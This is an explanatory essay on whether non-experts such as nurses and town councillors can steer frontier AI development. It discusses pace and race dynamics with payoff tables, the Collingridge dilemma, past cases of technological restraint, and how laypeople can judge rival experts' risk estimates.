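# Can ordinary people help steer rapid AI development, and who should be responsible for what?

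## What it means to steer AI, and why outsiders seem shut out

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. A few companies build the most capable general-purpose models, which people in the field call frontier AI, and a few governments set the terms on which those companies operate. It is less clear whether anyone else, such as a nurse, a town councillor or a retired teacher, can affect where AI goes. These three are non-experts, meaning they have no professional knowledge of how to build or test an AI system, though the nurse knows more about a hospital ward than almost any AI engineer does.

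Making a difference in this sense means steering, or deliberately changing which AI systems companies build, how fast, under what conditions or for what uses, compared with what would have happened anyway. Suppose the councillor persuades her town to refuse a permit for a data center, and the company opens the same data center in the next county in the same month. She has changed where it is built, and perhaps spared her constituents some noise, but she hasn't steered AI. If forty towns refuse and the company opens a year late as a result, they have steered AI together. Similarly, a law that requires a test every company already runs changes nothing at first, and matters only if some company would later have dropped the test. Claims about steering nearly always rest on an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the town had agreed or the law had failed.

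People might steer four things. The first is pace, or how quickly developers release more capable models. The second is the direction of research, which includes the abilities developers pursue and how much effort they put into understanding and controlling their models compared with making them more capable. The third is the conditions of release, such as what tests a model must pass, who may use it and what outsiders may inspect. The fourth is use, such as whether a hospital lets a model draft discharge notes. Steering one of these doesn't necessarily steer the others. A hospital can ban a tool without slowing research, and a country that slowed research could still use existing models badly.

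At least one leading company treats pace as a choice, even though it sounds like the least promising of these. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged an industrywide pause in AI development while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic presumably finds stopping alone unattractive, since it asked its rivals to stop too, but its request makes sense only if stopping is possible.

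Steering is also different from adapting. A retired teacher who learns to recognize a cloned voice on the telephone has sensibly adapted to AI but hasn't changed its course. Nurses who bargain for the right to overrule scheduling software, rather than just learning to live with it, steer its use on their wards. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, describes how a user can choose freely among the options on a screen and still have hardly any say in what those options are. The distinction is less clear when enough people adapt in the same way, since a company that loses half its customers will change its product. But one customer's choice between two chatbots won't have that effect.

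### How a frontier model comes about

Training a frontier model takes vast numbers of specialized chips, and very few companies supply them. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Executives at these firms decide how many chips to make and whom to supply first, and governments can restrict exports.

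The chips go into data centers, of which the United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country. AI data centers worldwide can now draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state at peak demand. A company can't decide to build one alone, because it needs land, a grid connection and usually a permit, which involve a utility, a planning board and the people who elect or lobby the board's members. Residents have reason to take an interest, because data centers' electricity demand rose 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity demand as a whole, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Daly. Of all the steps before release, building a data center is the one where a town councillor is most likely to have a formal vote.

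In training, engineers run tens of trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) through the model, sometimes for more than 100 days, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the text better. Further training shapes how it behaves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, which covers the code, the machines and the oversight of the run, and research, which covers choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Claude, Anthropic's model, now does much of both. The company's staff still choose most of the goals, and outsiders can't easily find out what they chose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without the training code.

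Developers then test the model and largely decide for themselves what counts as good enough. Independent evaluators, organizations outside an AI company that test its models or examine its safety practices, depend on the access the company gives them. Evaluators and developers can also have close ties. Epoch AI, a research group that runs a very hard mathematics test, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before its release. Epoch AI disclosed in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that OpenAI had paid for the test and holds many of its problems and answers.

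The company also chooses the release date and terms. For 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025, the developer offered access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. The developer can later change or withdraw such a model. If a developer instead publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download a copy and nobody can recall the copies. The public mostly learns about releases through announcements such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists test scores and reports that the rollout is under way. Hospitals, school boards and employers then choose what to use the model for, and non-experts help make these decisions in each.

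Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, while universities working alone produced one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Epoch AI selects by hand which models count as notable, so the exact percentage means little, but no plausible revision of the list would make universities serious competitors. Making a technology doesn't necessarily mean deciding its course, though. Companies also build nearly all cars, but people without the skills to build one still won seat-belt laws.

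### Why specialists struggle to keep up

Even people who follow AI for a living lose track of its progress. The clearest record is in mathematics, because someone wrote down in advance what would be hard.

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models. Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians in 2024, when models were solving older mathematics tests too quickly, and added the hardest level, Tier 4, in 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, each condensing weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), recounts this history. When Tier 4 opened on 11 July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported 6.3% a few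 days later, a difference of less than one problem. Epoch AI wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro then solved 13% of the problems and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models from one another. This took fourteen months, although it had been expected to take decades.

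The first and last scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the group corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. In Tier 4, it repaired 12 problems and dropped 7, leaving 43. Some of the late jump may therefore come from correct answers that the old version marked wrong. OpenAI also had privileged access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI counted in the tier when it tested GPT-5.4 Pro, but this seems a weaker concern. GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen (55%) than on those it had (25%), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on the corrected version, though Anthropic had no such access.

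In September, one test still looked hard for AI models. Epoch AI also asks models for computer-checkable proofs of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, and Astra managed 2 out of 68, 量子位 reported. But on 6 October, OpenAI published another model's results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release within the week in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof that a computer can check line by line, which leaves more than half for people to check. OpenAI had already withdrawn three results and repaired fourteen. According to *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, the financier Alexander Gerko had warned around the time of Astra's launch that there weren't enough mathematicians to work through what AI was producing.

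The companies' own records show the same pattern. Before Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company adopted. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. In September it wrote more than 90% of code contributions, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which cites the company's stock-market filing. Anthropic concedes that the volume of code is a poor measure of progress. The length of the tasks that its models can finish unaided is a better one. In March 2024 Claude could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later it could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, twelve hours. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's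 AI research and development by September 2026, and that Anthropic now publishes such figures so that outsiders can follow how fast AI is building AI.

Insiders have trouble following it too. The data that Anthropic uses to judge its own pace arrive late, and the company warns in the filing that it may not recognize a sharp acceleration until after it has happened, Europa Press reported. (METR, an independent evaluator, has since estimated that one is under way.)

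This is less discouraging for the nurse and the councillor than it sounds, at least in one respect. They can have a sound opinion on whether software should overrule a nurse without solving a Tier 4 problem. Specialists who keep being surprised are also less far ahead of everyone else in predicting what happens next than their titles suggest. The speed is a bigger problem for reaction time, the time between a development in AI and a response taking effect. A school board that began a policy in July 2025 and took fourteen months would have started when models solved one problem in twenty and finished when they solved nearly all of them.

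### Whether the public can steer, and whether it should

Some people think the course of AI development is fixed, which is a form of technological determinism. In *AI's development still depends on all of us*, Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation devoted to AI for the common good, recalls a student in central Illinois telling him with resignation that robots would do everything better than people. The more careful version of the argument is based on competition. A company that holds back loses customers to one that doesn't. If all American companies held back, Chinese companies, which made 30 notable models in 2025 to America's 50, would catch up. On this view, no company can slow down without falling behind, so what voters want makes no difference.

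This argument is serious and fits much of what companies do, but it explains the pace of AI development much better than the uses of AI. A race between laboratories doesn't oblige a hospital to let a model make its decisions. Not all the companies in the race believe the argument, either. Anthropic writes that even recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, is "not inevitable".

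Another camp accepts that people can choose AI's course but doesn't want the public to make the choice. Some in this camp would leave it to experts. They argue that someone who can't read a safety evaluation can't tell a good rule from a useless one, and that frightened voters might ban harmless tools while ignoring dangerous ones. Others trust markets, because customers show what they value every day by what they pay for, and companies respond faster than any legislature could. Both arguments have force, but neither settles what risks and costs other people should bear. Knowing how a model works doesn't tell an expert how much risk a town should accept for it, and many of the people who know most are paid by the companies that build these models. Customers pay for what helps them, and the price of a subscription may not reflect the effect on their neighbors' electricity bills.

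Dhar thinks the public can and should steer AI, and he cites industrialization as a precedent. It brought 80-hour weeks in dangerous factories until labor movements won the weekend, safety laws and an end to child labor. He suggests that people start locally, by asking a city council whether its services use AI, or an employer how it evaluates the systems it buys. Daly wants a school board to publish a plain-language account of any AI contract before signing it. Parents could then see which pupil records the software draws on, who has access to them and who has the power to switch it off when it fails. The board would then have to explain which objections changed the final terms. The factory reforms are good evidence that people without technical training can change how a technology enters their lives, but much weaker evidence that they can do so quickly, because those reforms took generations.

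That leaves the possibility that the public can steer only some things. Gorbis (2026), a social scientist who directs the Institute for the Future, comes close to this view. She argues that technologies have some inherent capabilities, but their effects on a society depend mostly on what its economy and politics reward. AI's effects then depend on who owns, funds and regulates the chain from chips to applications, and a European chain might favor workers where an American one favors a handful of companies. On this view, people do have choices, but those who already hold power make many of them. The proposals from Dhar and Daly are also consistent with limited public influence, since nearly all of them concern uses or disclosure, and neither writer offers a case in which residents slowed the training of a frontier model.

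Hardly anyone would deny that the public can steer some part of AI development, so "partly" is a useful answer only if it specifies which parts, how much and by what lever. A lever here is any means of changing what AI developers or governments do, such as a vote, permit, lawsuit or strike. Steering involves five tasks. First, people have to find out what they can still change, so that they don't spend effort on decisions that can't be reversed. Second, they have to learn enough to judge the issues and whom to believe. Third, they have to decide what they want, and a nurse and a councillor may want different things. Fourth, they have to act, through governments or on the companies directly. Fifth, they have to check whether they got what they were promised, and whether it came soon enough to matter.

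## Working out which parts of AI's course can still be changed

Anyone who hopes to steer AI first has to answer those who think it can't be done. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put that view about as strongly as anyone has. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

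Barnett and colleagues base part of their case on the fact that inventions tend to arrive in several places at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminum. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, so the world would have had telephones even without Bell. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in language models. By their estimate, the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If they are right, stopping one inventor or company would achieve little.

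They then argue that a machine could in principle do any task, so a country that goes without AI would soon be much poorer than its neighbors. Military rivalry also pushes countries toward AI. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to prevent it, because no conventional weapon is nearly as powerful.

Both pressures work through selection, which can produce a result even if nobody wants it. Suppose ten rival firms can each buy a machine that cuts costs by a third and makes the work miserable. Nine refuse, but the tenth buys it and undercuts them. A few years later, the other nine have either bought the machine too or closed. Every surviving firm now uses it, even though nine of the ten owners disliked it. Conquest, or the fear of it, can have the same effect on states as bankruptcy has on firms.

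This process works only when rivals can ruin one another, an advantage is large enough to decide the contest, and there is time for the losers to drop out. Where these conditions are missing, people's wishes matter again. A county hospital won't close just because the hospital in the next county drafts its discharge notes faster. Selection also acts only on what helps a competitor win, so competition explains the pace of AI better than its uses.

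Barnett and colleagues also claim less than their title suggests. They accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that people can give it up permanently. Pace and use are two of the four things people might steer, so people may still have a good deal to decide even if this version of technological determinism is right.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, disputes the rest of the inevitability thesis. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, so a society can know about a useful technology and still not adopt it. Renewable energy became competitive with coal only after governments and investors paid for decades of losses. Today's AI industry grew partly out of choices that made little commercial sense at the time, such as Google's decision to publish the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Drago also calls the thesis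 unfalsifiable, because whenever people abandon a technology, defenders of the thesis can reply that the technology wasn't decisive or that someone will build it later.

These examples show that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, sometimes shifting an arrival by decades, but not that anyone can permanently forgo a technology with a large and immediate military benefit. Barnett and colleagues are more convincing on that narrower point. Drago is less fair when he asks why Mechanize needs to recruit engineers if its goal is inevitable, because someone can consistently believe that a thing will happen anyway and want it sooner.

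Accelerationists want AI to develop faster. Fortune (2023) quoted a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths. Barnett and colleagues likewise expect cures that would extend billions of lives. This argument assumes that AI can be slowed, so it can't be combined with the claim that steering is impossible. But it does show that delay could do harm. People who propose to slow AI by a year should be able to say what the year would achieve, and why they couldn't achieve it by slowing something with fewer medical uses.

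### Deciding before anyone knows enough

Even if people can steer AI, they have to choose when to do it, and acting early and acting late both have drawbacks. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. While a technology is young, people could control it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control is "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers constantly cite the dilemma but ignore most of what he wrote about getting out of it.

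Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions they could correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. He called a decision corrigible if people would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it cheaply. He recommended keeping several technical options available, so that a society never depends on just one, and choosing many small units over a few huge ones. He accepted that small units cost more to run, but thought being able to change course was worth the extra money.

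He also listed signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power stations and the space shuttle. A data center for training frontier models has all four, while a hospital's monthly subscription to note-drafting software has none at first. But the hospital becomes more dependent on the software as it lets typists go.

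He also warned about energy planners who forecast high growth in demand to be safe, built power stations to meet it, and then watched consumers adjust to the plentiful supply. The forecast seemed to come true because people had acted on it. Something similar could happen with data centers if companies that have built too many put AI into every product to use the extra capacity.

Collingridge recognized that competition makes all this harder. When firms or countries compete to perfect one technology, they stop exploring alternatives and listen less to criticism. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but never explained how to identify them or how they could prevail against richer opponents.

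*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the dilemma mathematically. Society learns about a technology by doing, as a developer scales it up, and by waiting, as slow side effects appear. Scaling up can't be undone, so learning by doing may commit everyone to something dangerous, while waiting postpones the benefits. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, but cares too little about harm to others or stands to gain too much.

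In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the best policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator raises or keeps the same as evidence comes in. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer privately knows. The idea suits non-experts, because a town or a legislature can set a pace for the next step without forecasting the whole course of AI development. But the model includes only one developer and assumes the regulator can always enforce the cap. With a second developer abroad, the regulator would have to worry about a race.

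### The race argument as a game

The usual race argument is that no company or country can risk slowing down, because its rival won't. A small table helps show when this is true. Two developers each choose between racing and pacing, which means slowing down enough for safety work to keep up. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one developer, and they are the same for the other with the roles reversed.

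| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome is for both developers to pace. A developer that races while its rival paces gains a lead worth 3, but with a risk of disaster. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that paces while its rival races gets nothing.

A developer's best choice depends on the probability, *p*, that it thinks the other developer will pace. Pacing yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better when *p* exceeds two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pace should race, although both would do better if both paced. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but each will cooperate only if confident that the others will.

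If the reward for racing against a pacer rises from 3 to 5, racing yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Pacing would be better only if *p* exceeded 2, which is impossible for a probability. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other developer does, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. Between these two cases, the confidence a developer needs before pacing makes sense rises with the reward. At a reward of 3.5, it must be more than 80% sure that its rival will pace, and at 4 even certainty gives it no reason to pace.

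In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describe two AI races, one between companies and another between Washington and Beijing. They note that the companies use the second as an excuse for the first. They argue that both races are stag hunts, meaning that the racers would gain more by slowing down together than by getting briefly ahead and risking a disaster that would hit the winner too, but each needs assurance that the others will also slow down. That would take inspections and a witness whom all sides believe, and they propose a global citizens' assembly for this role. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) made much the same argument earlier about states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

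Their case depends on the lead being worth less than the shared slowdown. If a developer believed that a short lead would bring lasting dominance, or that disaster was unlikely, the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* attributes roughly this view to people who want the United States to race, and argues that they exaggerate the prize and overlook that racing makes opponents race too. Since each side acts on its own beliefs, one confident racer is enough to prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. If China thinks the lead is worth 5, and the United States knows this is what China thinks, the United States should race even if it would much rather pace.

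More detailed models give similar results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause, and assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. When the states fear a loss of control enough, both pause out of self-interest. When they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. In between, they can face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader pauses while the laggard tries to catch up. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the paper concedes that the conditions for a moratorium, a temporary legal ban, currently look limited.

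*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms whose risk of disaster grows as their models get further ahead of safety research. The firms race if the risk grows slowly, but racing can't last if it grows fast. At middling levels of risk, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, so expectations determine which one occurs. Pacing also becomes harder if a firm can hide its newest models for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Faster safety research favors pacing but doesn't rule out a race.

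All these models treat pacing together as better than racing together, at least once the danger is large enough. Accelerationists reject that premise. If delay would lead to millions of deaths and the danger is small, two racers do better than two pacers, and there is no dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, two reckless players do better than two careful ones until the maximum risk of disaster passes about 13%. Above that, two careful players do better, though recklessness remains tempting in every round. The 13% comes from invented payoffs and isn't an estimate for AI. But much of the disagreement between accelerationists and their opponents is about how likely disaster is, which a payoff table can't settle.

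Outsiders can change the payoffs. If a government fines any developer that races, and the fine lowers the developer's payoff by 2, racing yields only *p* in the stag hunt and 3*p* in the prisoner's dilemma. Pacing still yields 4*p*, so it is the better choice in both games as long as there is any chance that the other developer paces. Voters who can't read a safety evaluation can still elect a government that imposes the fine. The fine works between two companies under one law. Nobody can fine both the United States and China, so getting them to pace depends on inspections, which raise *p*, and on whatever makes a lead less valuable.

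### Technologies that people held back

People have held back potentially profitable technologies before. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, draws lessons from the group's detailed studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Genetic engineering and human cloning are two more examples.

Nuclear power is the best evidence that ordinary people can hold back a powerful industry, but it is also a warning that they may use that influence badly. Local opposition stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964 and grew into national movements. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to shut its plants down. The restraint has lasted for decades in some countries but never took hold in France. AI Impacts estimates that safety rules made American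 plants ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants under construction, engineers also learned more slowly how to build them cheaply and safely. The group thinks the public got this badly wrong, causing thousands of deaths a year in some countries, presumably because people burned coal instead.

This form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Here the resistance came mostly from climate scientists and environmental groups. *AI Impacts' Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the proposal to 1974 and reports that a prominent journal editor broke the taboo on researching it in 2006. Papers on the subject then increased more than twentyfold in two years, which suggests that a few respected scientists can hold back a great deal of research. Opponents still stopped outdoor experiments. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion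 to $10 trillion a year, but nobody knows whether the restraint has done good or harm. Opponents say the method is unproven, but that is partly because they blocked the tests.

Vaccine makers could have tested covid vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers. Ethics boards have kept such trials rare since the 1970s, after public outrage at earlier abuses of research subjects. The boards tend to refuse these trials because they are blamed for failures but get little credit for successes. Their caution protected volunteers for half a century, but it probably led to many deaths in the pandemic. AI Impacts' estimates range from "many thousands" of lives lost in its summary to as many as a million in its list, so the size of the harm is very uncertain.

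The early history of genetic engineering is more encouraging. In 1974, before there was an industry with billions of dollars at stake, a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. The next year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to review them. After hearing from both sides, the panel recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977. Regulators later relaxed many of the rules when the feared accidents did not happen. The delay was short and probably did little harm, and officials could loosen the rules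 as they learned, which is close to what Collingridge recommended.

Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a counterexample. After Scottish researchers announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many governments banned the cloning of babies, with support from scientists and churches, and the restraint has held for almost thirty years. It has probably done good, because cloned animals often died before or soon after birth, and few people needed the technology. Barnett and colleagues reply that even fully developed cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. That is a fair reply in the case of AI, because its advantages could come within months.

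*AI Impacts' Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that somebody resisted and then studies the promising examples. These cases show that restraint is possible and suggest how it works, but not how often attempts succeed. They also can't establish whether a feature such as a frightening accident made the difference, because failed attempts may have had it too. Barnett and colleagues mostly list failures, such as American limits on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Nobody has a full count of successes and failures. AI Impacts lists GM crops, which some countries rejected, only as a plausible case that it hasn't investigated.

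AI Impacts also questions whether anyone in its cases was really tempted to go ahead. Most of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to people who breathed cleaner air rather than to the companies that built the plants, whereas AI companies clearly expect to keep much of the value they create. The group adds that outsiders can spot a half-built reactor, while a data center used to train a model looks much like one used to update a search engine. If a single powerful system could endanger everyone, restraint as successful as the campaign against nuclear power wouldn't be enough.

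### A test for a target

Three questions can help someone with limited time choose which AI developments to try to change. Can people reverse the development now, and will they still be able to in a few years? How few actors control it? If people stop it in one place, will it simply move to another?

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett (2026), contains the fullest list on reversibility. It lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of halting AI development, which Barnett wants them to keep. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett at Mechanize. He considers the political influence of AI companies reversible, but thinks recovering control would be difficult once chips have spread to many unknown places. He thinks it would be almost impossible to undo the release of a catastrophically dangerous model or the discovery of more efficient ways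 to train one. These are one researcher's judgments, and he admits that people may not recognize the point of no return when they reach it.

Control is most concentrated early in the process, at the few factories that make advanced chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips, which is hard to hide, while running the finished model takes only a few. Acting early also becomes less effective over time, because the computing needed for a given ability falls by an estimated threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, which governments can monitor if the chips are in one building. At the fastest rate, it would take fewer than 30, and governments can't monitor every group of chips that small.

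The question about displacement is the easiest to forget. A ban in one country may send the work to another, so Peter Barnett thinks almost any lasting restraint needs international inspection. The table applies the three questions to five possible targets, and its judgments on chips, dangerous models and training methods mostly follow Barnett's.

| Target | Can people reverse it? | Who controls it? | If stopped here, does it move? |
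|---|---|---|---|
| Production of advanced chips | With difficulty, once the chips have spread | A few factories and their suppliers | Slowly, since rivals need many years to catch up |
| Publishing a dangerous model's weights | Almost never | The few companies able to train one | Only if another company publishes something similar |
| Better training methods | Almost never | A fairly small group of researchers in several countries | Yes, wherever the researchers go |
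| One new data center | Before construction, yes; afterward at great cost | A company, a utility and a local council | Usually |
| A hospital's use of AI | Yes, until staff lose the skills it replaces | The hospital's managers and regulators | Hardly |

A good target is a decision that people can still change but may soon be unable to, that few actors control, and that will last once made. The release of dangerous model weights does well on all three criteria, although most people have little influence over it. Better training methods do badly, and a campaign against them would probably waste its members' time. Unlike the release of weights, the hospital is a good target because it is close at hand and easy to correct, so people can experiment and make mistakes there. But success would change only one hospital.

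For the councillor deciding on a data center, the test favors setting conditions over refusing. If she votes no, the company will probably build in the next county. If she makes the permit depend on the company paying for its own grid connection, residents get a benefit that lasts even if the next county approves a data center. She should still ask for terms that a later council can revise, because nobody on the current council knows what the building will be used for in five years.

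## Learning enough to judge, and choosing which experts to trust

Before the councillor can write conditions into a permit, she has to work out which conditions would matter. She needs to know how much electricity the building will use, who pays if the estimate is wrong, what the council can change after it signs, and whether the engineer telling her all this works for the company. She doesn't need to know how a company trains a model. She will get most of her answers from other people, so a large part of her task is deciding whom to believe.

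It helps to separate technical questions from questions of value. How often a model suggests a wrong dose is a technical question, and testing the model is a better way to answer it than relying on anyone's opinion. But engineers have no special authority on questions of value, such as how many wrong doses a hospital should accept in exchange for shorter waits, and which patients should bear the risk. Divya Siddarth, founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on democratic ways of governing AI, bases her case for public involvement on this distinction. She told Naismith, in *Democratizing AI*, that it would be unrealistic to ask a passer-by how to evaluate a model. She would rather identify the decisions that depend on values and give people a say in those.

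Sometimes the two can't be separated. Suppose a hospital tests software that warns nurses when a patient is about to get worse, and 50 of the 1,000 patients in the test do get worse. On a sensitive setting, the software catches 45 of them but raises 200 false alarms. On a strict setting, it catches 35 and raises 50 false alarms. The vendor can truthfully call the strict setting more accurate, because it makes 65 mistakes rather than 205. But that count treats a missed patient as no worse than a false alarm. Anyone who thinks a missed patient is more than 15 times as bad should prefer the sensitive setting, unless so many false alarms would lead staff to ignore the real ones. A nurse can judge that risk better than the vendor can. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company makes the same kind of judgment when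 it declares a frontier model safe to release.

Courses in AI literacy mostly teach people to use AI carefully, but not to help govern it. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, found this in all four public frameworks they examined, including those of UNESCO and the US Department of Labor. They want courses to also teach people to question the assumptions behind a system's answers and to take part in making the rules. They haven't tested whether such teaching works.

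*We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI course in which small groups meet for five 90-minute sessions. It involves no mathematics, and the facilitator needn't be an expert. Librarians and other staff at New York University rated their understanding at just over 4 out of 10 before the course and about 6 afterward. Only 30 people completed both surveys, and most were still unclear about algorithms. The course evidently made people feel more capable, which may help them speak up at a council meeting, but the ratings don't show whether their judgment improved.

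### Whether the public can judge complex matters

The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to simplified pictures of a world too large for them to see. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he gave up on the ideal of a citizen with an informed view of every issue, because he had never met one, even among presidents and professors. He gave the public the smaller role of backing a side when insiders disagree, based on outward signs such as which side will submit its case to open inquiry.

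The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but not the small role for the public. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he observed that the person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He warned that experts who don't hear from the public become a class with interests of its own. Dewey wanted better reporting, education and local discussion, though he was vague about how to get them. Michael Schudson, a historian of journalism, has argued that later writers exaggerated the quarrel between the two men.

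Dewey's and Lippmann's ideas are both useful for AI. Like Dewey's shoe-wearer, the nurse who has answered 200 false alarms knows the problem firsthand, and no engineer can replace her testimony. But nobody has yet lived through a loss of control over advanced AI, so nobody can describe its harms from experience. Lippmann's test is more practical for that risk, because a voter who can't read a safety evaluation can still see which companies let outsiders examine their models and publish what they find.

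Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, takes a harsher view of voters in *Against Democracy* (2016). One vote almost never decides a national election, so a voter gains almost nothing by studying the issues, and many know very little. Those who do follow politics often treat it like a sport. Brennan compares such voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. He argues that citizens can rightly complain when ignorant voters choose the government that rules them, just as the defendant could. He suggests experimenting with rule by the knowledgeable, for instance by giving extra votes to people who pass a test.

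Critics object that the people who pass would tend to be richer than those who fail, and may not know what the others need. Brennan answers that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country, and that an ignorant vote doesn't protect the person who casts it. Landemore, the political scientist who proposes a global citizens' assembly on AI, argued in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large and varied groups can judge better than a few clever people, because their members notice different things and their mistakes cancel out. But mistakes cancel out only if people err in different directions, and most people have erred in the same direction on AI, by underestimating its pace.

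Brennan's argument is most convincing for technical questions in national elections. It is weaker for a nurse on a hospital committee of twelve, whose vote may well decide the outcome and who therefore has a reason to study the issue. It is weaker still for questions of value, because a test can't establish whose idea of an acceptable risk is correct.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Voters will find that experts disagree widely about whether people could lose control of AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models do what people intend, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists his estimate with two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three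 years, if governments don't regulate AI and developers don't slow down together. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support such figures.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably choose between rival experts. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

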